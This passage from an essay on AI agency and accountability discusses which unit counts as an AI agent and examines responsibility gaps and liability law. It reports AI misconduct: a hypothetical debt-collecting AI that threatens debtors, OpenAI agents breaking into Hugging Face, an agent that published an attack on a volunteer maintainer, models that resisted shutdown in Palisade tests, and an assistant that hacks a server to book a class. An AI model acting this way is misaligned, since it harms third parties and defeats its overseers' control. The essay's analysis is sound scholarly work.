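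Chalmers and others therefore consider the model as it takes part in a single conversation, whatever machines it runs on. This fits how a debtor would describe the collector she dealt with, which remembered what she said and seemed to be working towards something. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks this lasting collector is an illusion. A model runs its calculations again for each token, or piece of text, it produces. According to Birch, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one run to the next, which is too little to make a lasting individual.

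Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the transcript carries over. The model stores intermediate results for every earlier token and uses them to produce the next. In one experiment, researchers asked the model Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before Claude began the new line, its internal activity already represented the word "rabbit", and this steered the line towards that ending. The representation worked rather like an intention. If a different model had taken over halfway, it would have received the words so far but not the plan, and might have ended the line with "habit".

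This answers Birch well, at least about what happens within a conversation. It also gives Beckmann and Butlin a reason to think that switching models partway through replaces one mind with another. Chalmers prefers to say that a single individual, which he calls a thread, continues through the switch.

Conversations have the same drawback for accountability as the runs of July 2026. A collector may have finished its work before its debtor complains, which would leave nobody to answer her.

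### Personas

Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a stable set of dispositions that people can interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits. Developers train models to present the persona of a helpful assistant. Knowing whether a collector still has that persona or has switched to the bully persona helps us predict what it will do next.

Recent evidence from inside the models suggests that a persona is more than a style of writing. At each step, a model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *persona vector* is a direction in that space that tracks a character trait. Chen and colleagues found such directions by prompting a model to show a trait, such as flattery, then prompting it to suppress the trait, and comparing the activity. Pushing the activity along the direction strengthens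 the trait, and pushing the activity the other way weakens the trait, so activity along the direction affects what the model writes and isn't just a by-product of it.

Persona vectors also help to explain why OpenAI's GPT-4o began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after researchers trained it further on examples of insecure computer code. Training on secure code didn't have this effect. The insecure examples seem to have moved the model towards a malicious character it could already produce, which was easier than teaching it only to write insecure code.

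Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles and compared their internal activity in each role. In one model, four directions in that activity accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles, while the other two models needed eight and nineteen. The main direction ran from roles close to the helpful assistant, such as librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon. When a conversation gradually led a model to claim that it was conscious, its activity drifted away from the assistant end, and the claims stopped when the researchers limited the drift.

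After a conversation of this kind, Beckmann and Butlin asked a model ten times who it was, and each time it called itself a "ghost in the machine". They then shifted the stored results from the model's own earlier turns towards the assistant, without changing the transcript, and asked ten more times. It called itself a language model every time. They describe the result as preliminary, and it concerns one model in one conversation, but it suggests that a persona lasts partly because the model draws on its own earlier activity.

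They propose two candidates based on this evidence. On the *instance-persona view*, a mind is the part of a conversation during which one persona is active. The thirty arguments would then contain thirty bullies, each of which replaced a polite collector partway through. On the *model-persona view*, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produces a given persona wherever it appears, so there would be one bully, active in thirty conversations at once.

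Anyone who holds the first view has to explain why the bully remembers everything the polite collector learned. Beckmann and Butlin discuss Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed drastically after an iron rod went through his brain. His acquaintances said he was "no longer Gage", but we usually think the same man survived with a different character. A defender of the instance-persona view can reply that we think this because Gage kept his body, and a collector has no body. But Gage also kept his memories, as the collector does.

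The second view explains why a user who loses an account, starts again with the same model and brings out the same character might feel she has found an old friend. However, the bullies don't share what they learn, so one may believe the firm has closed for the day while another believes it is open. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times. The view also needs personas to have natural boundaries, and the evidence for these is thinner. They find partial support for boundaries around three personas, namely the assistant, the malicious character and the one that claims to be conscious. The bully might turn out to be just a role the assistant plays.

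*This Is So Claude!* (2026) objects that something can control a recurring disposition without unifying its occurrences into one lasting subject. This seems right. If a drug made thirty people irritable by acting on the same part of the brain, there would still be thirty irritable people. The thirty bullies differ from one another much less than people do, but each still has its own conversation to remember. So the persona is a good place to look for attributability, because the character lies there, while answerability depends more on the memory held in a conversation.

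### Deployments and groups

The firm probably has a name for its debt collector, and that name refers to a configured deployment, which is a model with its instructions, tools and permissions. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) uses "agent" for this level. A deployment can outlast any conversation, and the people who set it up can say what it is for. But they can also change every part of it, and an outsider may steal its credentials or slip new instructions into a message. If the exact instructions defined the agent, the firm could change one sentence and say that the collector who threatened people no longer exists.

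Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the deployment from the model, the running process and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated. Engineers identify these in different ways. A running process can carry a short-lived certificate that proves its identity but not what it will do next. A delegated permission should become narrower whenever one system passes it to another, so that no system gains powers its human principal never granted. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking a chain of several such handovers. They also cite figures according to which only about 22 per cent of organisations give agents their own identities, while nearly 46 per cent run them on shared keys. If our thousand collectors share a key, an investigator with only the key as evidence can't tell which forty made the threats.

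Better ways of identifying AI systems are being developed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, mention secure digital identities and separate identifiers for different conversations with the same model, though they think it is too early to say whether these will work at scale. Such schemes would help establish which conversation produced a threat, but they wouldn't settle whether the conversation is the agent, because someone has to decide what to identify before assigning identifiers.

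The last candidate is the group of cooperating copies. The collectors have a common aim, and their shared file works as a memory. We need to mention the group to explain the ten polite threats, because each copy that made one was acting on something another copy had written. List's reasons for treating organised companies as agents could apply here. But shared instructions aren't enough to make a group an agent. A thousand thermostats set to the same temperature don't form one, and collectors that each wanted to recover the most money might hide useful tips from one another. A group can also include members that don't want to join in what the rest are doing, as was the case with some of the agents in July 2026.

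### Whom a sanction would reach

If the authorities wanted to sanction the AI agent itself, by ending, restricting or retraining it, what they would affect depends on which candidate is taken to be the agent.

| If the agent is | A sanction would reach | The same agent next month would be |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Every copy anywhere, including those doing other work for other firms | Anything that runs the same weights |
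| The program on one machine | Whatever conversations that machine is handling | The same program on the same machine, probably with other debtors |
| One conversation | One collector, if its conversation is still open | That conversation, if it resumes with the same model |
| A persona in one conversation | The bully in that conversation | That conversation, if the bully is still active |
| A persona across a model | The bully wherever it appears, but not the ten polite threateners | Any conversation in which the same model becomes the same bully |
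| The configured deployment | All thousand collectors | Whatever runs with the same instructions, tools and permissions |
| The cooperating group | All the copies that worked together | A group with the same aim and shared file, even if every copy is new |

Ending the forty conversations would be the most precise sanction, but it would hardly deter anyone, since the conversations were going to end anyway. Retraining the model would have a more lasting effect, but it would also change the copies that book train tickets. Restricting the deployment would affect 960 collectors that threatened nobody. That is collective punishment if the collectors are separate moral agents, but it is no injustice if they are only parts of one agent, since that agent made the threats.

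### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), writing as lawyers and philosophers who want sanctions to work, distinguish two kinds of identity in *How to Count AIs*. *Thin* identity connects each action of an AI system to a human principal. In our example, it would let a debtor trace a threat to the firm, or to an outsider who had taken over one of the copies. *Thick* identity sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with its own coherent goals, so that the law can hold those units liable too.

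Arbel and colleagues argue that thin identity isn't enough because the people behind an AI system often can't foresee or monitor what it does. If a shop worker went on a murderous rampage and only his employer could be liable, the law couldn't deter the person who knew the plan and could most easily drop it. Similarly, an AI agent may pursue its goal in a harmful way that nobody suggested. If a sanction would set that goal back by more than the harmful act would advance it, a competent agent has a reason to refrain. Arbel and colleagues therefore look for goal-seeking that responds to incentives, and they don't need to know whether the system is conscious.

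For the same reason, Arbel and colleagues want the law to identify agents by how goals are divided up. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, so Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if the twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and only punishing both will deter them. Arbel and colleagues would treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

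The collectors could be like either pair. If each wants to recover its own debt, it may not matter to one collector that another has been switched off. If they want only that the firm's debts be paid, a sanction matters to them only if it reduces the total recovered. It is hard to find out which they want. Arbel and colleagues suggest that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. They cite tests by Palisade Research in which some models resisted being shut down more often when told that the machine held their only copy. But the warning might have prompted the models to imitate stories about machines that want to survive.

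Punishing both twins may be a good deterrent, but sharing a goal with a thief doesn't make someone a thief. The unit that Arbel and colleagues want law to track may therefore not be the one that deserves resentment. This isn't an objection to their proposal as a way of influencing behaviour, since they set moral personhood aside.

Arbel and colleagues would have AI systems act through registered companies that people own, using a digital key to authorise whatever the company does. Officials would not be expected to work out which AI systems share goals. Any AI system that controls a key needs the company's money and computing power to pursue its goals, so it should share control only with systems it trusts to have the same goals. Arbel and colleagues predict that companies that get this wrong will waste their resources and fail, and they call the result "markets for personal identity". The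 prediction is plausible over the long run, but it assumes that whatever first holds the key has fairly steady goals, and a badly organised company could threaten a lot of debtors before it went bankrupt.

### What a body settles

We rarely have to ask which thing is the agent when a person acts, because memory, character, goals and the power to act all come in one body. Someone who makes a threat is in one place at a time and can still be questioned a month later. For an AI collector, memory belongs mostly to the conversation, character depends on the model and its persona, goals come partly from the instructions, and the power to act comes from the permissions. Parfit used imaginary surgery to separate things that usually go together in a person, but copying an AI system routinely separates some of them.

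Even when agents have bodies, we can't always tell which one did something. Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian case in which a DNA test couldn't show which of two identical twins had fathered a child, and a court ordered both to pay support. But everyone knew there were two men and that one was the father. With the collectors, we could have a perfect record of every message and still disagree about how many agents there were.

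That disagreement doesn't show that there was no agent. We should conclude that only if every candidate failed the conditions for agency. Blurred edges don't establish this, just as two towns can exist even if nobody can say where one stops and the other starts. Nor does a long list of candidates show that there were several agents, since each candidate has to meet the conditions. Stored weights don't, because they do nothing. A collector in a conversation might, if it represents what the debtor has said and its goal steers its replies. The group might as well, and then there would be agents of different sizes, as there are when a clerk and her company both act.

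Answerability also requires continuity with the act. Any understanding that the threat was wrong is more likely to be in the conversation, but the deployment is more likely to still exist when somebody asks about it. The conversation and the deployment would be less distinct if an AI agent kept its own memory and worked under the same permissions for years.

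## Whether AI agency leaves people less responsible

If no part of an AI system can yet answer for what it did, we might expect the people who built or used it to answer instead. Some philosophers think this would sometimes be unfair, and that nobody is responsible for some of the harm AI does.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with how we divide responsibility for ordinary machines. Someone who burns her house down with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible. An operator learns from the manual what to expect from a machine, which gives her control over it and makes her responsible for using it. Sometimes nobody is at fault. A NASA technician might be steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle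 falls into a hole, we don't blame the technician, and society bears the loss.

Now suppose the vehicle steers itself and learns which terrain is easy to cross. If it falls into a hole, the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that his method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it gained on Mars. Matthias makes similar points with a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor, and a robot dog that starts galloping to save its battery and injures a child. Systems that learn by trial and error while in use are bound to make errors, so an error needn't mean that anyone built the machine badly.

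Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something we would normally call a war crime. He considers the designers, the commanding officer and the machine, and rejects all three. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes Sparrow's argument against holding the officer responsible, which is that officers would then sometimes be entirely responsible for actions they couldn't control.

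Together, these arguments amount to something like this:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires being able to foresee it.
2. Nobody can foresee and control everything a learning system does.
3. The system can't be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of what learning systems do.

Sparrow takes this as a reason not to use such weapons. Matthias thinks that giving up learning machines altogether isn't realistic.

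### Finding fault earlier, or taking responsibility on

Anyone who believes an AI system could be a moral agent will reject the claim that it can't be responsible, but most replies are about the people involved.

A drunk driver can be blamed for hitting a cyclist because he could foresee that he might hit someone, even if he couldn't foresee whom. Similarly, the makers of the robot dog could have predicted that a toy that keeps changing how it moves might run into children, though they couldn't have predicted a particular gallop. Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate point, but it covers many of the cases people worry about. Schieman, writing about lethal robots, grants that people who release them will, in an obvious sense, be responsible for what the robots do.

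This reply fits the July 2026 intrusion well, because we can criticise OpenAI for running its test without better monitoring even if nobody there foresaw the attack on Hugging Face.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the military chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem. For example, the general who sent a weapon into a crowded town and the officer who ignored a fault report could each be responsible for part of what went wrong.

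The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap, partly because people can be responsible in several ways. One of Matthias's own examples supports Tigard's view. Researchers built a system to detect lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, and designed it to err towards false alarms rather than missed tumours. If a false alarm leads a healthy woman to believe for a month that she has cancer, she may have no one to blame. But the researchers can explain to her why they chose to favour false alarms.

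These replies leave a smaller gap, because an AI system may do harm of a kind nobody could have expected even when people take every reasonable precaution. The philosopher Peter Königs questions whether such gaps are a problem even if they exist. We already live with accidents like the one on Mars. Sparrow can answer that war is different, since he thinks the laws of war require someone to be responsible for an unjustified killing, and no such rule applies to lifts. People may still find it harder to accept an injury from something that pursued a goal than from a falling branch, but that alone doesn't show that someone should be to blame.

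Maximilian Kiener suggests that people can close a responsibility gap by taking responsibility voluntarily. Before using an AI system, a doctor might tell her patient to come to her if anything goes wrong. She would then owe the patient an answer even for an error she couldn't have prevented. Her assurance gives the patient someone to talk to, which may be most of what he wants. It doesn't make her guilty of anything, and it works only if she has a real choice. If a hospital made its most junior doctor give this assurance every time, she would be taking the blame for other people's decisions.

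### Three votes for one release

Sometimes nobody seems responsible even though everyone involved is an ordinary adult who could have acted differently. Suppose a company releases an AI model if at least two of its three reviewers approve. Ana, Ben and Chloe all vote yes without reading a test report that describes a serious flaw, and the flaw later injures someone.

Ana is right that her vote made no difference. If she had voted no, the release would still have passed by two votes to one. The same is true of Ben and Chloe. By a "but for" test, which checks whether the harm would have happened without a particular person's action, none of the three is to blame. Yet if Chloe had read the report and voted no, Ana and Ben would both be to blame, because either could then have stopped the release. It would be strange if Chloe's carelessness excused the other two.

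Under another test, a person contributed if their vote belongs to a group of yes votes just big enough to pass the release. Here, any two yes votes were enough, and both were needed. Ana's vote forms such a pair with Ben's and another with Chloe's, and the same is true of the other two reviewers' votes, so all three count as contributors. The test doesn't measure how much blame each deserves, since a reviewer who voted yes after reading a falsified report would also count as a contributor.

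If an AI system casts Chloe's vote, Ana's and Ben's votes are still enough to pass the release, so both of them still contributed. If Ben votes no while Ana and the system vote yes, Ana could have stopped the release by voting no. The system's vote might still partly excuse her. If it had caught every serious flaw for years, she might reasonably have trusted it, and she would then be less to blame for not reading the report. But she would have the same excuse for trusting an equally reliable colleague.

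### Rules that always leave somebody responsible

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proved in 2018 that choosing a voting rule under which somebody is always responsible, as a company might try to do, is harder than it sounds. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) summarises the result and its conditions.

The result concerns groups whose members all judge the options at the same time, using criteria fixed in advance. For example, the company might require a model to be secure, lawful and well tested. Ana's only objection is that the model isn't secure, Ben's is that it isn't lawful, and Chloe's is that it isn't well tested. Each of them would reject the model, but each criterion passes by two votes to one, so the company releases it. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma.

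People in this position can rarely guarantee that an option will fail. Braham and van Hees therefore ask whether someone neglected the most effective action for preventing the outcome. They say that responsibility is *fragmented* if different people are responsible for different aspects of the outcome, as when one reviewer is responsible for the judgment that the model was secure and another for the judgment that it was lawful. They prove that, in this setting, a procedure that never leaves a gap and never fragments responsibility must be a dictatorship, in which one person determines the group's decision.

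This doesn't mean that companies need dictators, because fragmented responsibility is often acceptable. In most hospitals, for example, a surgeon answers for the operation and an anaesthetist for the anaesthetic. The result also depends on everybody judging at once. Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao studied decisions made in several steps, and found that when everyone knows what has happened so far, the procedures without gaps are exactly those they call *elected dictatorships*, in which the process always reaches a step where one member can guarantee either outcome. A simple example is a committee that elects a chair and leaves the decision to her.

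Jiang and Naumov consider procedures in which each person acts once, in a fixed order, knowing what the others have already done. They count someone as responsible for a bad outcome if she could have prevented it by acting differently, whatever anyone did afterwards. Many such procedures always leave exactly one person responsible for a bad outcome, and not all of them are dictatorships. But Jiang and Naumov prove that, under the usual assumptions of computer science, there is no efficient general method for checking whether a given procedure always leaves someone responsible for a bad outcome.

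Being responsible in this sense is different from being to blame. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and the lorry behind, too heavy to stop in time, hit his car and broke his neck. By this definition, the uncle was responsible because he could have prevented the collision by driving on, and the lorry driver was not. Most of us would want to know why the lorry was following so closely, but the model starts after the driver made that choice.

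Jiang and Naumov's *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) adds another way to fill gaps. Suppose our reviewers vote in the order Ana, Ben, Chloe, and all vote yes. None of them could have guaranteed that the release would fail, so there is a gap. But if Ana or Ben had voted no, Chloe could have stopped the release, and would have been responsible if it went ahead. Ana and Ben are therefore *second-order* responsible, meaning responsible for nobody being responsible. Jiang and Naumov prove that when *n* people each act once in order, somebody is always responsible at some level no higher than *n*.

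This technically fills the gap, but Chloe escapes responsibility at every level because she voted last. The problem is worse if an AI system that can't be responsible votes last instead. Once Ana has voted yes, Ben can no longer ensure that somebody will be responsible, because the AI system might approve the release even if he rejects it. So Ben escapes responsibility too, although he is exactly as careless as he was when Chloe voted last. On this account, AI does leave a person less responsible. I doubt that anyone injured by the release would accept this as a reason to excuse Ben.

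### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In practice, people may avoid blame without relying on a theorem. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. Willison (2026) reported on his blog that the agent responded with a link to a post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping. Shambaugh had reserved the task so that new programmers could learn from it.

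The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later. Shambaugh reproduces the operator's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported that someone had commented, the operator usually told it to reply without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. After people complained, the operator told the agent only to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

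The agent's instructions came partly from a personality file, which described it as a "scientific programming God" and included a line telling it not to stand down when it was right. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when that line had appeared.

We can't be sure that the operator was telling the truth. Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20 per cent chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was only posing as an agent. People do pose as agents, and 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* notes that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had contained a lot of clearly human activity.

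The operator is responsible for something in all three cases, but we need to know how autonomous the agent was to decide what the operator did wrong. If the agent acted alone, the operator had still given a combative program a public blog, told it not to ask before replying, and left it running after it had attacked someone. If the operator ordered the post or wrote it, the claim that "the agent did it" is a lie.

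In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, Adam Schiavi, an intensive-care doctor and bioethicist, warns of "responsibility laundering", in which people avoid answering for an AI system by saying that the system did it. He thinks that granting AI even limited legal personhood would make this excuse official. Instead, he wants every agent to have a defined range of permitted actions and a publicly named person who authorised it and can switch it off. That person would remain answerable even if the agent went beyond its permissions.

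This proposal resembles Kiener's, except that Kiener's doctor volunteers, whereas Schiavi wants a named person for every agent. Schiavi requires that person to have real authority over the agent, which should make it harder for a company to nominate a powerless employee. His fear about personhood doesn't explain what happened to Shambaugh, though, because nobody had granted MJ Rathbun any legal status. The operator escaped being held responsible mainly by staying anonymous, and would have done so even if everyone had agreed that the agent was only a tool.

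### What experiments show about blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American adults to read a story about a man named Henry Brown, an AI system and hundreds of hacked bank accounts, then rate how much each party was to blame on a scale from 0 to 100. About 50 to 80 people read each version of the story in the table.

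| What the story said | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown told the AI to hack the bank | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| Brown asked for money quickly, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |
| Brown asked for money, and the developer had skipped proper security tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |
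| Brown asked for money, and the story described the AI as two components | 28 | 70 for the language model, 79 for the tool that acted | Not in the story |
| The AI told Brown to hack the bank | 87 | 57 | Not in the story |
| The AI asked for money, and Brown chose to hack | 94 | 26 | Not in the story |

People blamed Brown much less, by 1.36 standard deviations, when the AI chose the hacking than when he ordered it. We would expect them to blame him less even if an AI's autonomy did not itself reduce blame for its user, because Brown asked for a crime only in the second case.

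In one version, Brown asked the AI for money. In another, he only mentioned to it that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI also chose the goal. People blamed him just as much when the AI had this extra autonomy, although groups of this size could have missed a modest difference.

People also blamed a human more than an AI for the same act. They gave Brown 94 points of blame when he chose to hack the bank and gave the AI 74 when it made that choice, a difference of 0.94 standard deviations. This doesn't fit the idea that people use machines as scapegoats, at least when a human is available to blame.

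Adding a negligent developer lowered Brown's blame from 50 to 36 but did not significantly change the AI's. Carro and Lagnado infer that adding a human to the story affects how people judge the other human but not how they judge the AI. The evidence for the drop is weaker than it looks, because the version that scored 50 mentioned Brown's political campaign and the one with the developer didn't. Brown scored 45 in an earlier study of 50 participants that also left out the campaign. The drop from that score is only about nine points and could easily be due to chance. However, the version with the developer also said that Brown had gone grocery shopping instead of supervising the AI, which should have made him look worse.

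People blamed the developer more than they blamed the AI, even though the AI had chosen to commit the crime, so blaming the AI didn't free the developer from blame. But we can't tell whether people would have blamed the developer more if they had seen the AI as an ordinary tool, because no version of the story tested this.

Carro and Lagnado say their results run counter to the responsibility gap. The results do suggest that people will go on blaming humans when AI causes harm. But Matthias and Sparrow asked whom it is fair to blame, and their argument is strongest when everyone has been careful. The developer in Carro and Lagnado's study had skipped the tests. A version in which the developer had run every known test would better show whether people blame humans who seem to have done nothing wrong.

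Other experiments give mixed results. According to Carro and Lagnado, Joo found in 2024 that people who saw more of a mind in an AI system blamed it more and held the human less accountable. Two studies of self-driving vehicles found that people blamed the human less than the system. Stuart and Kneer found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same farming decision, and a healthcare study found little difference between humans and AI. So blaming a machine probably reduces blame for its user in some settings, and seeing a mind in the machine may be one cause, but the evidence that it reduces blame for developers is much weaker.

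Gabriel Lima and colleagues reported in 2021 that people wanted to punish automated agents even though they didn't think the agents had mental states and didn't expect the punishment to deter or to serve as retribution. This desire could make it easier for a company to satisfy the public by announcing that it had deleted a model. But the finding doesn't show that people would then forgive the company.

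### Hiding people behind components and procedures

Describing an AI system's separate parts can also draw attention away from the people involved. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, among the versions with an innocent request, participants blamed Brown least when the story explained that the AI consisted of a language model, which made the plan, and a separate tool, which carried it out. His request was the same as before. He scored 28, well below both 45 and 50, so the missing political campaign is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Participants didn't have to divide a fixed amount of blame, but they may still have felt that less was left for Brown when more parts did the work. An accurate engineering report on an accident could unintentionally have the same effect.

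Organisations can similarly hide the people responsible. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* describes a bargain officials have long accepted. They follow the rules and set aside their own convictions, and in return they carry little or no blame for decisions that comply. This makes government more predictable, and it works well enough if someone higher up answers for the rules. If an AI system makes the decision instead and no one higher up answers for the system, the result is what the paper calls an "ethics sink", an arrangement in which responsibility is lost.

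The framework attributes such sinks to design decisions, not to AI itself. A benefits office can choose whether its system records who approved each rule. If its managers believe that AI is bound to be unaccountable, they may not think to ask for that record, and nobody will be able to tell a claimant why she lost her benefits. The managers are responsible for that, even if none of them saw her claim.

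## How law holds someone liable for what AI agents do

A woman who loses her benefits because of an AI system can go to court without first settling whether the system is a moral agent. Courts have long awarded compensation for injuries caused by horses, boilers and contaminated food. If the same methods work for AI agents, the law can provide a good deal of accountability even when the system that acted can't itself be held to account.

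Four forms of liability matter most here.

| Form | Who pays | What the AI system must be or do | What the person behind it must have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone whose carelessness caused the harm | Play some part in causing the harm | Owed the victim care and taken too little |
| Strict liability | Someone who runs a special risk, however carefully, such as the keeper of a tiger | Cause the kind of harm that makes it risky | Chosen to run the risk |
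| Product liability | The maker or seller of a defective product | Count as a product, with a defect that caused the harm | Made or sold it, often without any need to prove carelessness |
| Vicarious liability | An employer, for a wrong an employee committed in the course of the job | Count as something like an employee, and commit a wrong | Given it the job |

Negligence, strict liability and product liability treat an AI system like any other object, such as a boiler. Vicarious liability fits less well because it makes an employer pay for a wrong that someone else committed, and the AI system would have to count as that someone.

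American law mostly avoids this difficulty. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A company therefore can't escape liability by arguing that its software acted outside its assigned work. That defense sometimes works for human employees. Arbel and colleagues cite a California case in which a hospital was not liable for a sexual assault by an employee because the assault was outside the scope of his job.

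Treating software as a tool stops a company from shifting liability to the software itself, but the victim normally still has to show that somebody was careless, that a product was defective, or that some other ground for liability applies. Dickinson Wright's summary, "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does", is therefore too strong as a rule about accidents. A driver whose brakes fail without warning, for example, doesn't usually have to pay for the crash just because the car was her tool.

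### The airline's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. The airline's chatbot said passengers could apply for its reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The chatbot linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt paid full fare, applied within the week, and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline refused the refund.

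In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including chatbots. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He answered that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The decision is famous for the separate-entity argument, though Air Canada may not quite have made it. The airline's actual argument went further, since it would also have freed it from liability for what its human staff told passengers.

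Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, not merely because it owned the chatbot. He found that the airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada objected that the right answer was elsewhere on the site, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was more reliable than another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

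Moffatt v. Air Canada is a weak precedent because it is a small-claims decision that other courts needn't follow, and because Air Canada didn't explain how its chatbot worked or produce the contract terms it relied on. But the reasoning is hard to fault for a chatbot that answers customers' questions. Nobody had to find out why the chatbot gave the wrong answer or whether it understood bereavement. The airline, unlike the chatbot, could apologise, correct the chatbot and pay in a way that was of use to Moffatt.

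### Harm that nobody expected

An airline can easily foresee that a chatbot will get a fare rule wrong. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes a harder example from a Singapore discussion paper of May 2026. A woman tells her AI assistant to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server holding her data is down for maintenance, so the assistant hacks it, and other people's personal information leaks. Its reasoning record shows that it would normally have checked with her first, but it decided she was asleep and the class might fill up.

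A victim of the leak who sues for negligence has to show that a particular defendant owed him a duty of care, breached it, and so caused his loss. The company that built the model had never heard of him or the server. Defendants need only have foreseen the general kind of harm, which helps the claimant when a bank's trading agent loses money through an odd glitch, but a cyberattack is very different from the harm anyone would expect from booking a class. He would also need the training data and system logs to find out whether the cause was the model, the safety rules around it or the woman's instruction.

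Looking for the programmer's intention may not help either. In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2*, a trading program made cryptocurrency deals at 250 times the market rate, and the court looked at what its programmer had in mind. That was reasonable because the program did exactly what he had written it to do, but no programmer had the midnight class in mind.

California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, calls it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). It is a strong protection against the responsibility laundering that Schiavi fears. The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers systems with varying levels of autonomy, so a defendant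 gains nothing by showing how independent its system was.

However, AB 316, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The company behind the class-booking assistant couldn't argue in a Californian court that the assistant acted on its own, but it could argue that no reasonable company would have expected a cyberattack. Much of the argument for a responsibility gap can be made through this foreseeability defence. AB 316 also creates no new duty, so the victim still has to win under existing rules, such as the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, as summarised in a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

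Product liability covers more cases because it depends on whether the product was defective. Dickinson Wright reports that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against an AI chatbot company go forward. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after the sale, so a maker couldn't defend itself simply by saying that its robot dog learned to gallop into children after it was sold. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the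 claimant has shown to be likely.

The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses such as Moffatt's fare. Only individuals can claim, so a patient injured when an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers might recover damages from the agent's maker, but the hospital would need another legal ground to recover its own losses. A maker can generally avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

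A company that must pay for every accident its AI agent causes, regardless of fault, has a reason to test the agent, because testing can reduce the number of accidents. If testing halves that number, it roughly halves what the company pays. The Business Times objects that liability regardless of fault removes the incentive to test, since a company that tested its agent thoroughly would owe the same payout as one that didn't. This overlooks how often each company would have to pay. The objection is stronger when testing can't reduce the risk much, or when a company would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage.

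### Who broke in, and who meant to

Hacking law is harder to apply to AI agents because it depends on what people intended. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents entered other people's systems without permission, but nobody at OpenAI intended them to.

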